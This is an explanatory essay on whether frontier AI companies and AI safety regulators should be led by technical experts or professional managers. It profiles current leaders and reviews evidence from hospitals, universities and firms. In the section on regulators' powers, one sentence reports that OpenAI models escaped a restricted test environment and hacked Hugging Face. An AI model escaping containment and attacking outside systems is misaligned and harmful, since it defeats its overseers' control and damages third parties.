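# Should AI developers and AI safety regulators be led by technical experts or professional managers?

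## What do the two kinds of leader bring, and who leads AI developers and regulators now?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. There are only a few, most of them American and some Chinese. Since late 2023, governments have also set up public bodies that test these models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Britain created its institute in November 2023, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar organisations in ten other countries.

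Some people think an organisation's leader should come from its own field, as when a doctor runs a hospital. Others think management is a profession in itself, and the job should go to someone trained in it. Researchers have studied this disagreement for decades in hospitals, universities, firms, banks and public agencies. It is newer in AI, where the stakes are unusual because the leader may have to decide whether a model is safe to release, using evidence that few people outside the field can understand.

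### Experts, managers and hybrids

A *technical expert* here means a leader whose earlier career was in the organisation's core work, such as AI research in an AI company or medicine in a hospital. A *professional manager* is a leader whose training and career are in running organisations (business, law, finance, administration) rather than in the core work. A *hybrid leader* is a technical expert who also has management training or long management experience. Whether someone is a technical expert depends on the job they did before taking the post. A chief executive who has spent ten years in meetings with AI researchers has probably learned a lot from them, but that does not make him or her a technical expert.

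Akiko Murakami, who heads Japan's AI Safety Institute, is a fairly clear hybrid of technical expert and manager. According to Stanford HAI's *Akiko Murakami*, she spent 16 years at IBM Research on natural language processing (getting computers to handle ordinary text) and related work, then five years on Watson, IBM's AI product. In 2021 she moved to the insurer Sompo Japan, where she became an executive.

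Other people are harder to classify. Arvind Raman runs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement institute, and since July 2026 has also been acting director of its small AI testing centre. According to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026), he was an engineering professor at Purdue University from 2000 and most recently its dean of engineering, with research on atomic force microscopy, human biomechanics and electronics manufacturing. Atomic force microscopy images surfaces at the scale of atoms. That is a form of measurement, which is NIST's core work, so he is a hybrid at NIST. The AI centre's core work is evaluating AI models, so there he is a distinguished scientist from another field with considerable management experience.

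Nate Burnikell moved in the other direction, from management toward technical work. According to the UK government's biography page, *Nate Burnikell*, he started in the civil service with an internship scheme and the graduate Fast Stream, then worked on taskforces on Covid and Ukrainian refugees. Until 2023 he was a professional manager. He then became head of safety in the taskforce that turned into Britain's AI Security Institute, and later, as deputy director of the institute's research unit, he set research strategy and led the technical teams. He is now the institute's chief strategy officer. The biography lists no research of his own, so by the definition above he is still a manager, though three years of directing research have given him far more exposure to the technical work than you would expect of one.

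Part of the trouble is that "core work" means different things in different organizations. In an AI company it means AI research and engineering, and in a testing institute it means testing. The EU AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act, so an official who has spent a career drafting and applying European rules has a decent claim to be an expert there, but not at an AI company.

### Four kinds of knowledge that "technical" runs together

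People who ask for a "technical" leader often have quite different skills in mind. One is building models, which involves choosing the training data, designing the network, running training across thousands of chips and working out what went wrong when results are poor.

Testing models for danger is a separate skill. A tester must design trials that reveal abilities a model may not show in ordinary use, then judge how much a clean result rules out. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* describes a plan to test for cyber and biological dangers and for a model's capacity for deception. Being very good at making a model write code doesn't give someone special knowledge of pathogens, and a biologist who can tell whether a model's advice would help make a weapon may never have trained a model.

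Another kind of expertise is safety management, as engineers and managers practise it in hazardous industries such as aviation, chemicals and nuclear power. They study how small failures combine, collect reports of near misses, separate the people who check safety from those with deadlines to meet, and decide in advance who can stop the work. Some of this already appears in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, each company allocates four responsibilities for serious risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) names them as risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance, and relates them to best practice in other safety-critical industries. Roughly, the people whose decisions create a risk own it,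 others support them and monitor the risk, someone independent checks that the arrangements work, and a body at the top oversees the whole. A gifted model builder may never have worked under such a division of responsibility, which may be familiar to a plant safety manager who doesn't know what a training run is.

The last kind is knowing how to run a large organisation, which includes recruiting, managing budgets and contracts, handling legal matters, dealing with ministers or investors, and getting departments that dislike each other to cooperate. People implicitly count this as technical expertise when they point to a leader who has "run a big engineering operation", though it isn't technical in a narrow sense.

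A person can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. The US centre has had three heads since April 2026, and two of them had contrasting backgrounds. Collin Burns came from the technical staff of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. According to the trade news site MeriTalk, his successor, Chris Fall, had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science and then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. Burns's experience was in the first kind of knowledge and Fall's was mostly in the fourth.

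An organisation can also spread the four across several people. Elizabeth Kelly, a former White House economic adviser, was director of the US body when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. *New Leadership Team Announced for U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Werner, 2024) lists the people around her: Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, to lead the testing of advanced models; Mara Campbell to run daily operations; Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer; and others for long-term vision and foreign relations. This works only if the director can tell whom to listen to and when, and much of the dispute is about how much technical knowledge that takes.

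### What the three posts decide

The chief executive of an AI developer has the widest reach. He or she hires the heads of research and safety and divides money and computing power between them, so the chief executive affects whether the safety team has enough computing power to run its tests. The chief executive also usually makes the final decision on when a model goes on sale and whether to halt a training run that has produced something alarming. Less visibly, whether an engineer's warning reaches the chief executive, and how quickly, depends heavily on what he or she asks about.

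European rules now put some limits on this discretion. The European Commission explains that, under the code of practice, companies must give the people who hold the four risk responsibilities enough staff, money, computing and access to information, and must promote a healthy risk culture. But a company's own management still decides first what counts as enough.

Board members appoint and dismiss the chief executive, approve the largest spending and can demand evidence before a release. A non-profit foundation has a say in choosing directors at OpenAI, as does a trust at Anthropic. Directors work part-time and learn most of what they know about the company from the executives they supervise. A director who cannot tell a weak safety report from a sound one has to trust the summary.

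Agency heads differ most in what they can decide, because governments have given them very different powers. The head of Britain's AI Security Institute chooses what to test and whom to recruit, but the institute relies on companies' goodwill because it has no legal power to make them hand over a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. The head's job therefore includes maintaining good relations with the companies.

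The EU AI Office has stronger powers. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that, according to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, complying with the office's requests for information, and where necessary for access to models, becomes mandatory from August 2026. Its powers still have gaps. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites press reports that it was unclear whether the case was covered, since the Act generally exempts testing before release, and that the office's safety unit has only about 40 people.

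The US centre, first named the AI Safety Institute and then CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Its head also does not control the government's strongest tool. The government froze Anthropic's most powerful models in June 2026 with an export-control order, which another part of the Commerce Department controls. The head of CAISSI can test and advise, and can try to warn the right officials.

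Japan's institute has an even softer role, which is mostly coordination. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) describes its task as supporting public and private efforts, and twelve ministries and five research bodies take part in the institute. A council under the Cabinet Office reviews government policy, while the institute's director chairs the committee that assesses its projects.

### Who holds the posts

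Dario Amodei addressed the UN Security Council as Anthropic's chief executive in September 2026, according to Japan Today's *AI leaders warn U.N. of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. In Britain, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as the institute's directors on 30 November.

Henry de Zoete, the senior of the two, took over in August from an interim director, Adam Beaumont, who returned to the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports. De Zoete had been a special adviser in the education department, founded a technology start-up in 2014 and sold it, then became the Prime Minister's adviser on AI and led the work of setting up the institute he now runs, according to Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. By March 2026 he was a part-time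 AI and investment adviser in the science department, as Trendall (2026) reports in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*. So he knows the institute's purpose and politics very well but has not done its testing. Until the end of September, Jade Leung worked beside him as chief technology officer. She had helped to build the institute's technical research and has since become its part-time vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

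Lucilla Sioli has led the EU AI Office since it opened in 2024. She has two doctorates in economics and has worked at the European Commission since 1997 (European Digital Innovation Hubs Network, *Lucilla Sioli*). She was previously the Commission's director for AI and digital industry (Agence Europe, *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office*, 2024). Her remit covers the EU's AI strategy, research funding and promoting AI in sectors such as healthcare and robotics, as well as checking models (Innovative Health Initiative, *Lucilla SIOLI*).

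Leaders in this field change quickly, so the last column gives the latest date with firm confirmation. Meta's AI unit, Microsoft AI, DeepSeek and the EU office may have changed heads since then.

| Organisation | Head | Training | Previous job | Last confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | Computer science at Stanford, no degree | President of Y Combinator, a start-up investor | September 2026 |
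| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | PhD in physics | Vice president of research, OpenAI | September 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | Computer science; PhD in cognitive neuroscience | Neuroscience researcher; earlier ran a games studio | July 2026 |
| Meta's AI unit | Alexandr Wang | Studied at MIT, no degree | Chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data | 2025 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Elon Musk, through the parent company SpaceX | Degrees in physics and economics | Chief executive of SpaceX and Tesla (still) | 2026 |
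| Microsoft AI | Mustafa Suleyman | Philosophy and theology at Oxford, no degree | Chief executive of Inflection AI; earlier co-founder of DeepMind | 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | Electronic and communication engineering | Co-founder of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm | 2025 |
| CAISSI (US) | Arvind Raman, acting | PhD; engineering professor | Dean of engineering, Purdue University | November 2026 |
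| AI Security Institute (UK) | Henry de Zoete | Career in politics and start-ups | AI and investment adviser, UK science department | November 2026 |
| EU AI Office | Lucilla Sioli | Two PhDs in economics | Commission director for AI and digital industry | 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute (Japan) | Akiko Murakami | IBM researcher in language processing | Executive at Sompo Japan (still at the Sompo group) | July 2026 |

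Founders lead most of the companies. Only Amodei and Hassabis came up through research, and none of the seven leaders is a career administrator hired to run someone else's firm. Among the public officials, only Murakami has worked as an AI researcher. The textbook comparison between promoted specialists and hired managers therefore fits the agencies loosely and the companies hardly at all, and entrepreneurs, who are neither, hold several of the most powerful posts.

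### The two cases

Those who want technical experts in charge say that leaders cannot judge what they do not understand. An expert can tell a serious warning from a routine one without help, and is harder for staff or companies to fool. Good researchers will only work for a leader whose judgement they respect. An expert also knows what good work looks like, and so sets better goals and picks better people. The management scholar Amanda Goodall includes much of this argument in her *theory of expert leadership*, the claim that organisations do better when their leader has deep knowledge of the core work. The view has support in AI. Hassabis wants a new US watchdog with winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, on its board and world-class technical experts on its staff, Axios reports. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that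 she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts".

Defenders of professional managers argue that a leader's daily work is hiring, money, law, negotiation and settling quarrels. People can train in these skills, and a brilliant scientist may have none of them. An organisation that promotes its best researcher can lose a researcher and gain a bad boss. Leaders can also hire people with technical knowledge, which in AI goes out of date within a few years. Experts may trust their own judgement too far, especially on questions just outside their speciality, and may grow too attached to what they helped to build. An expert who leads a regulator may also bring the outlook and friendships of the companies it must check, and perhaps the hope of a later job there, because almost everyone who has trained a frontier model did so at one of those companies.

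Much of this is compatible, since an expert can learn to manage and a manager can work closely with good scientists. The main dispute is whether a leader without technical knowledge can recognise good advice when the advisers disagree.

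## Do organisations do better when their leader knows the core work?

Organisations led by experts in their core work tend to perform better. Researchers have found this pattern in universities, sports teams and companies, and in some but not all studies of hospitals. It is harder to establish whether the leaders cause the better results, because successful organisations can attract strong candidates and often choose eminent experts.

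### What expert leaders know, and how it might help

Goodall (2012), in *A Theory of Expert Leadership*, writes expert leadership as a function of three inputs, EL = f(IK, IE, LC). IK is inherent knowledge, meaning technical knowledge of the core work together with high ability in it. IE is industry experience, or time spent in the sector. LC is leadership capabilities, which cover management training and experience as well as personal traits such as resilience and self-control. Goodall doesn't specify the function's form, so she claims only that performance should rise with each input.

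Inherent knowledge matters most to her, and she sets the bar high. The leader should be about as good at the core work as the organisation's best people. An academic who gave up research early to become an administrator doesn't qualify. Nor does a hospital manager who has spent a whole career in hospitals and knows their finances inside out, because the core work of a hospital is medicine and Goodall counts only its doctors as core workers. (She classes nurses as support staff, which plenty of people in hospitals would dispute.)

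The third input gives management skill a larger place in the theory than it first seems to have. Goodall says that experts must also be excellent managers, and that being very good at the core work does not show that someone can lead people well. Her ideal is therefore a hybrid leader, and she objects to boards that treat management skill as sufficient.

She suggests several ways expertise could improve results. One is through strategy, because people who have spent twenty years in a field tend to run an organisation according to that field's values. She cites Barker and Mueller, who found in 2002 that firms spent significantly more on research and development when the chief executive had an advanced science degree, while advanced training in business or law made no difference.

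Leaders who know the core work can also raise standards, because it is easier to demand a level of quality that they have reached themselves. They also need some competence to judge whether a new idea is any good. Expert leaders may hire better too. Goodall points to American schools, where heads who had attended more selective universities tended to recruit teachers with stronger academic records. She thinks outstanding people recognise talent and don't mind appointing someone better than themselves, but admits that recruiting people like oneself can lead to discrimination.

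Expert leaders are also more credible to specialists, who more readily follow someone who has done their job well. Outsiders such as donors and job applicants see an expert's appointment as a sign of what the organisation cares about. Experts also know what conditions specialists need. Goodall expects leaders without that knowledge to rely on targets and close monitoring, which tend to make creative people less productive. She also thinks experts care about the work for its own sake and are therefore more patient about profit.

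The oldest evidence for leaders who know the core work concerns their ability to judge it. In 1967 Andrews and Farris studied teams of scientists and found that a supervisor's technical skill predicted researchers' creative performance better than the supervisor's ability to motivate people, maintain good relations in the group or give staff autonomy. Barnowe got similar results in 1975. But these supervisors worked alongside the researchers, so the findings may not apply to chief executives, who are usually several levels further up.

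Goodall also describes where the theory might fail. Experts who have succeeded in one area may become overconfident in others, and a surgeon may be a poor judge of preventive medicine. Rival specialists may suspect a leader of favouring his or her own discipline, which Goodall says is why the London School of Economics never appoints its own academics as director. She expects expertise to matter less in an organisation with several different outputs and no obvious core. The level of expertise should also suit the work. A laboratory at the frontier of research may gain from a Nobel laureate in charge, but one that runs fairly simple tests probably won't.

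### Doctors at the head of hospitals

Hospitals are a good place to test the theory because doctors run some and professional managers run others, and outsiders publish scores of their quality. In *Physician-leaders and hospital performance*, Goodall (2011) used the 2009 *US News & World Report* rankings of the top 100 American hospitals in each of three fields: cancer, digestive disorders, and heart care and surgery. This gave 300 places, with some hospitals on more than one list. She counted chief executives with a medical degree as physicians.

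Hospitals led by physicians scored higher in all three fields. In cancer they averaged 31.6 out of 100, against 23.6 for hospitals with other chief executives. In her regressions, the gap was 8 to 9 points, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread). Of the 51 physician-led hospitals on the cancer list, 33 were in the top half.

People usually quote this result as "25% higher", but they disagree about what it is higher than. Goodall's 2012 paper compares physician-led hospitals with the average hospital, while City, University of London's *Global Advances in the Application of ‘Expert Leadership’*, a summary of her work by her own university, compares them with hospitals led by general managers. The cancer scores of physician-led hospitals are about 13% above the list's average and 34% above those of manager-led hospitals. Neither version fits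 these figures very well, so the gap in points is safer to rely on.

Scores also varied far more among the physician-led cancer hospitals, with a standard deviation of 16.3 against 4.2 for the rest, so some very high scorers were probably raising their average. Goodall checked for this by using rank order instead of scores, and by dropping every hospital that appeared in more than one list. The pattern held both times. Still, whether the chief executive was a doctor accounted for only about 9% of the variation in cancer scores. Her later estimate, that a leader's expertise explains roughly a fifth of organisational performance, looks generous by comparison.

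*Leadership Practices, Organization Structure, and Other Factors* (Sankisa, Tatum and colleagues, 2024) found much the same in the 2022–2023 rankings, using a broader sample of 546 hospital groups and independent hospitals. Physicians headed 22% of them. After allowing for size, ownership and some organisational features, those led by physicians had 1.59 times the odds of a higher rank (95% confidence interval 1.27 to 2.00). Physician chiefs were concentrated in the top quarter of the ranking, with no clear pattern below that.

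Other measures of quality give a weaker result. *Comparison of Quality Measures From US Hospitals* (See, Shreve and colleagues, 2022) used patient surveys and a national safety grade, each covering about 1,800 American hospitals in 2019. Before adjustment, hospitals led by physicians had 1.70 times the odds of a better score for patients' willingness to recommend them. After adjustment for ownership, size, region and teaching status, the odds ratio fell to 1.38, with a confidence interval of 0.98 to 1.93, which just includes 1, meaning no difference. The adjusted odds ratio for patients' overall ratings was 0.97. For the safety grades it was 1.03 in spring and 1.23 in autumn, and neither was statistically significant.

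Hospitals led by physicians therefore do well in the magazine's rankings and about as well as other hospitals in the surveys and safety grades. The way the magazine scores hospitals may explain part of this difference. The 2009 score was based partly on a survey of which hospitals doctors rated highly, and a famous hospital led by a famous doctor is likely to do well in such a survey whatever the care is like.

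Reviews of the wider literature are mildly favourable to doctors. Sarto and Veronesi (2016), in *Clinical leadership and hospital performance*, examined nineteen papers and found mostly positive links between clinicians in leading roles and quality of care. The financial results were less favourable, and doctors without management training may handle finances worse. However, the review covers clinicians in governance and management roles generally, so much of it doesn't bear directly on who should be chief executive. See and colleagues note that few empirical studies have examined chief executives' backgrounds and quality of care. *Does the Chief Executive Officer (CEO)'s Educational Background Have an Impact*, a paper on academic hospitals, reports no clear consensus in the literature on safety.

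Leaders are also hard to sort into doctors and managers because some are both. According to *Do health-care institutions perform better under leaders with medical or non-medical backgrounds?*, most medical leaders in some countries treat patients alongside their management duties. Goodall's hospital study didn't record leaders' management training or years of medical practice. A doctor with a business degree and twenty years in administration counts the same as one who came straight from clinical practice, so the results can't separate the benefit of knowing medicine from the benefit of knowing both jobs.

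### How strong hospitals could produce the same pattern

Goodall's finding that doctors more often lead the higher-ranked hospitals could arise even if chief executives had no effect on quality. Organisations choose their leaders, and good ones may choose differently, which is known as the selection problem. A hospital that has become famous over decades, through its wealth, its research and the specialists it attracts, probably has ties to a medical school and a board that admires eminent doctors. When its chief executive retires, the board wants an eminent doctor and can get one because the job is prestigious. A small commercial hospital with few such candidates appoints an administrator. A researcher who compares the two a few years later sees a doctor in charge of the better hospital and a manager in charge of the weaker one, though neither leader has changed anything.

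Among all the hospitals in See and colleagues' national database, 21% of those with a physician chief were major teaching hospitals, against about 4% of the others. Some 22% had 400 beds or more, against 7%, and only 10% were run for profit, against 27%. A new chief executive doesn't normally turn a small hospital into a large teaching one, so most of these differences must have existed before the chief was appointed. Statistical adjustment can remove the effect of measured features, such as the number of beds, but it can't do much about unmeasured ones, such as reputation or a board's ambition.

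The doctors who run hospitals are also a select group. Physicians headed only 6% of the hospitals in that database. They had succeeded in medicine and then beaten career administrators to the job, which suggests unusual talent for management. If so, the studies may be comparing exceptional doctors with fairly ordinary managers, and hospitals that appointed many more doctors would gain less than the averages imply.

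Goodall acknowledges this problem in the hospital paper, where she calls it assortative matching. Top hospitals may seek out doctors, and doctors may seek out top hospitals. *Study finds best US hospitals are run by physicians* (2011) reports her warning that data from one year can't settle whether doctors run hospitals better, and her call for research that tracks hospitals over time. She argues that the choice of leader is still informative, because the best hospitals have the widest field of candidates and tend to pick physicians. That is evidence of what successful boards believe. They may be right that physicians run hospitals better, but they may also want a famous name to help with fundraising.

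### Following organisations through time

One way to reduce the problem is to look at what happens after a leader arrives. *Highly Cited Leaders and the Performance of Research Universities* (Goodall, 2009) did this for 55 British universities and 157 of their heads. Every few years, the British government had panels of academics grade each department's research and used the grades to distribute money. Goodall counted the departments at each university that received the top grades in 1992, 1996 and 2001. She measured each head's scholarly standing by lifetime citations (how often other academics had referred to their work), adjusted for differences between disciplines. She then tested whether universities with more highly cited heads improved more in later rounds.

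*Why it matters who leads research universities*, by Goodall, found that universities led by more highly cited scholars improved more, after allowing for the university's income and the head's age and discipline. Because she measured change, a university got no credit for already being excellent. The heads had also earned about 95% of their citations before they took office, so their scholarly reputations can't be a by-product of running a successful university. Goodall offers these results as her answer to people who say that Harvard and Stanford simply attract and can afford distinguished presidents.

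This is a good but incomplete answer to that objection. A university council that has decided to become serious about research may hire a distinguished scholar as head and also start recruiting better professors. When the university improves, the new head gets the credit for a plan that came before the appointment. Controlling for income only partly accounts for this. The simple correlation between a president's citations and the university's rank is also weaker outside the United States. In Goodall's figures for the world's top 100 universities, it was 0.344 overall but only 0.140, and not statistically significant, among the 49 universities outside the country.

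University departments offer somewhat cleaner evidence. Goodall, McDowell and Singell (2015), in *Leadership and the Research Productivity of University Departments*, followed 169 heads of 58 American economics departments between 1995 and 2010. They measured how each department's share of articles in eleven leading journals changed after a new head took over. Having a head with one standard deviation more citations was associated with a later rise in output of half a standard deviation, which is a large effect. Once they accounted for citations, the number of papers the head had published made no difference. Neither did the head's own output while in the job, so the gain wasn't simply the head's personal contribution. The benefit levelled off at very high citation counts, though only ten heads were in that range.

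Economists often regard running the department as a chore, and the job can rotate, depending on age as much as aptitude. Strong departments are therefore less likely to have been competing for star heads. But deans still choose many heads, and the researchers say they can't establish cause as a randomised trial could.

A more convincing method would use changes in leadership that nobody chose. Some economists have studied what happens to a country or company when its leader dies. Goodall considered doing this for universities but found that too few heads die in office. Bennedsen's *Do CEOs Matter?* used illness instead, with data on 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012. When a chief executive goes into hospital, the firm keeps the same leader but temporarily gets less of their attention, so any change in performance can't come from the way firms and leaders choose each other. The study found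 that chief executives have an important influence on performance, but it didn't compare experts with managers.

Glenn (2026), in *Profit Pressures in Nonprofit Care*, examined whether hospitals with clinically trained executives responded more to new incentives that every hospital faced at the same time. In October 2011 the US government announced penalties for hospitals where too many patients had to return soon after discharge, and a related scheme rewarded good or improving quality. Glenn compared 62 non-profit hospitals that had a clinically trained person on the top executive team throughout 2010–2014 with hospitals that never had one, giving more weight to those in the second group whose earlier trends resembled the first group's.

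Both groups cut readmissions, but the teams without clinicians cut them by about 0.27 percentage points more, from an average of around 21%. The difference in deaths was too small to distinguish from chance. When she looked at chief executives alone, hospitals with a clinical chief appeared to do better, but the estimate was too imprecise to count for much. Much of the overall result may reflect medical directors, who far outnumbered chief executives among the clinicians in her data.

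This doesn't show that managers run better hospitals. Glenn argues that clinicians were already trying to improve care when it didn't pay, so the financial incentive changed their behaviour less, whereas managers acted once quality affected income. Non-profit hospitals without clinicians on the executive team responded much as commercial hospitals did. She also cites an estimate that about 40% of the national fall in readmissions came from hospitals being selective about patients, so a faster fall doesn't always mean better care. To check whether clinicians changed their hospitals or merely worked at hospitals with a certain outlook, she compared hospitals that had a clinical executive in 2012 with those that had one only in other years. She concludes that the executives themselves made the difference, and her estimates point that way, but none of them is statistically significant.

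Research outside the United States is also unsettled. Glenn mentions two studies. In one, Janke, Propper and Sadun found no association between chief executives and the output of English hospitals. In the other, deaths in Chilean public hospitals fell as older doctors left the top job.

### Which comparison the studies make

Nearly everyone who runs a university department is an academic, so the university research compares good scholars with less good ones. It supports Goodall's claim that more expertise is better, but it includes too few professional managers to show much about how they would do. The basketball research has the same limitation. In *Why Do Leaders Matter?*, Goodall, Lawrence Kahn and Andrew Oswald looked at some 15,000 games and found that coaches who had been outstanding players won more and did better in the playoffs. The link was stronger for coaches who had been named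 All-Stars, an honour for the league's best players. The coaches had played around twenty years before these results, so coaching success can't have caused their playing ability, but better teams may be more likely to hire great players as coaches.

A study of Formula 1 motor racing comes closer to comparing experts with managers. Goodall and Ganna Pogrebna studied every team over almost six decades and found that former racing drivers were the most successful team heads, ahead of former managers, mechanics and engineers with degrees. The link was stronger the longer they had raced. Success was measured by whether a car finished in the first three, which is not open to dispute.

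The Formula 1 finding depends on what counts as core work. Goodall defines the core activity as the one that attracts the most attention and income, which favours the driver. But a Formula 1 team designs and builds its own car, so an engineer could fairly claim to do core work too. If she had classed engineers as core workers, the same results would show one kind of expert doing better than another. Anyone who applies the theory to an organisation with several specialisms has to choose which of them are core, and that choice can determine the conclusion.

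### Companies

Large companies have been moving away from the expert leaders Goodall favours. She cites Carola Frydman's research on executives at fifty of the largest American corporations between 1936 and 2003, which found that business degrees became more common from the 1970s and that degrees in science, engineering and law became much less common in the 1990s.

Goodall and colleagues have since studied whether this matters by matching thirty years of profitability data for every company in Denmark with the background of its chief executive each year. City, University of London reports that return on assets (profit relative to what the company owns) was highest under people with decades of experience in the same industry. Accountants and generalists from other sectors did worse. Studying every firm avoids the bias that comes from looking only at famous successes. However, industry experience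 is the second of Goodall's three inputs, and someone can spend a career in shipping without ever having designed or sailed a ship. The selection problem also applies here, because a company in trouble is more likely to bring in an outsider, and its profits will be poor for reasons that have nothing to do with the newcomer.

*Eclipse of Rent Sharing* (2025), a study unconnected to Goodall's group, examines firms in the United States and Denmark where a chief executive with a business degree takes over from one without. Workers' earnings fall significantly, and so does labour's share of the firm's income, compared with firms whose leaders have no business degree. Tracking firms through a change of leader gives stronger evidence than comparing different firms at one moment. But the outgoing leader needn't have been a technical expert, as a lawyer or a self-taught founder would also lack a business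 degree. Shareholders might also regard a lower wage bill as good performance, so whether the organisation has done "better" depends on whose interests are considered.

### Bosses and the people who work for them

Some of Goodall's more recent work tests one of her routes by asking whether people prefer to work for someone who understands their job. She, Benjamin Artz and Andrew Oswald analysed data on about 35,000 British and American employees. They measured the immediate boss's competence in three ways: whether the boss could do the employee's job, whether the boss had worked up through the firm or started it, and whether the employee thought the boss competent. The boss's competence was the strongest predictor of job satisfaction. Goodall and Agnes Bäker found that academics were happier and less inclined to leave when they said their head of department was a distinguished researcher.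 Goodall has since found a similar pattern among doctors.

In most of this work the same person rates both the boss and the job, which is a weakness because people who enjoy their work may think more highly of whoever is in charge. The second measure is less open to this bias, because whether a boss founded the firm is a matter of fact. In one of the studies of doctors, the researchers also checked supervisors' clinical skill against objective data.

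The findings fit what 26 American and British university heads told Goodall in interviews for the 2009 study. They said that leaders who were scholars commanded more respect, understood the work better and set a higher standard for everyone else. University heads aren't neutral on this question, but the employees in the later surveys had less reason to flatter anyone. The surveys measure satisfaction, mostly with a supervisor whom people see every week. Satisfied specialists are probably less likely to leave, which matters a lot where good ones are scarce. But the surveys don't show that specialists would be equally satisfied, or work any better, if a chief executive they rarely meet had once done their job.

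## When do trained managers do better than promoted specialists?

Doctors ran nearly all of Chile's public hospitals for a long time, and in 2004, 99% of the chief executives had medical degrees. No law required this, but the heads of the regional health services, who chose the chief executives, were doctors too and seem to have believed that doctors did the job better. Starting in 2005, the government changed how it filled these posts, a few hospitals at a time, which let researchers see what happened when doctors had to compete for the job.

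### Chile opens the top job

*Managers and Public Hospital Performance* (Muñoz and Otero, 2025) covers the change through 2019. After a 2003 scandal over illegal payments to senior officials, Congress replaced discretionary appointments with open competitions. The civil service advertised each post online and in a national newspaper. An outside recruitment firm scored the applicants, a committee interviewed the best and shortlisted three, and the superior officer picked one. Pay for hospital chiefs also rose by about 25%. The job covered staff, budgets, buildings, equipment and the hospital's links with the rest of the health service.

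Of the 182 hospitals in the study, 88 adopted the new system. Muñoz and Otero compared each of the 88 with hospitals that hadn't yet switched, from eighteen months before the change to three years after it. Deaths in hospital fell by about 8%, from 2.58 per 100 patients to 2.37. Deaths within 28 days of admission, including deaths outside the hospital, fell by 5.4%.

This is better evidence than the rankings of physician-led hospitals, because it compares each hospital with its own past. The adopters were larger than the other hospitals and already had slightly higher death rates, but those rates followed the same trend as the others' until the switch. The adopters also had little chance to improve their figures by attracting healthier patients, because Chileans with public insurance go where their local clinic refers them and hospitals can't legally turn them away. Muñoz and Otero checked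 whether patients were dying elsewhere instead, and found no significant rise in deaths at home or in neighbouring hospitals. To test whether any new boss has a temporary effect, they also looked at changes of chief executive before the reform, and found no effect on deaths.

The reform changed who became a hospital chief. By 2019, only 53% of chiefs in adopting hospitals had medical degrees. The share of chiefs who were doctors and had never studied management fell by about 30 percentage points, from 69% just before adoption. The share who were doctors with a postgraduate management qualification rose by about 15 points, from 20%. The share with first degrees in subjects such as public administration, business, accounting or engineering rose by more than 20 points, from 5%.

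Deaths fell by about 9% in hospitals whose new chief had some management training. They fell by about 3% under new chiefs without it, a drop that could be due to chance. Trained chiefs did almost equally well whether or not they were doctors, with deaths falling by 9.6% under doctors and 8.5% under non-doctors.

Talented people may be more likely to take management courses, so Muñoz and Otero don't conclude that the courses make better chiefs. They also define training loosely, counting an engineering degree or a short executive diploma. And since open competition and higher pay arrived together, they can't tell which attracted better candidates. They do have evidence that the higher pay didn't simply make people work harder, because deaths didn't fall significantly in the 13 hospitals where the same chief stayed on through the change. Muñoz and Otero cite more direct evidence for training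 from Giorcelli, who found that management training for middle managers and supervisors improved performance in wartime American factories.

The reform also reduced the number of doctors who left, even though more of them now worked for someone who had never practised medicine. This is the opposite of what you would expect from the surveys in which employees prefer a boss who could do their job. Staff wages didn't change. After talking to managers and doctors, Muñoz and Otero suspect that the new chiefs offered other things, such as flexible schedules.

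Other organisations may gain much less from the same kind of reform. Public Policy Institute (2025) describes a study of Chilean state schools, which began selecting heads in a similar way in 2011. With private schools as the comparison, the new heads were 0.06 standard deviations more effective, and pupils' grades rose by only 0.016.

### English hospitals and their chief executives

England moved towards general managers earlier. In 1983 Lord Griffiths, then deputy chairman of the supermarket chain Sainsbury's, recommended them in a report that Margaret Thatcher had asked for, and they gradually replaced management by consensus. Hospital boards later appointed their own chief executives, who often moved between hospitals.

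Janke, Propper and Sadun (2019), in *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector*, tracked chief executives who moved between hospitals to see whether good chiefs got good results at each one. Employers evidently thought some chiefs were better than others, since a chief at the 75th percentile earned about 12% more than one at the 25th, after allowing for differences between hospitals. But when a hospital did unusually well or badly under one chief on measures such as staffing, clinical outcomes, finances or staff satisfaction, that chief typically didn't repeat the result at the next hospital. A second version of the study, *The Role of Top Managers in the Public Sector* (2019), covers top directors in general and reports similar results.

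Janke and colleagues' result suggests that chief executives can't do much to change a hospital. If so, their background can't matter much either, though the study did not compare doctors with managers. The hospitals had 4,500 employees on average, and the chiefs who moved tended not to stay long. Janke and colleagues found some evidence that short stays and poor matches between chief and hospital explain the result. Muñoz and Otero add that English boards had no strict criteria for choosing chiefs, and that only about a quarter of English chiefs had postgraduate training in management.

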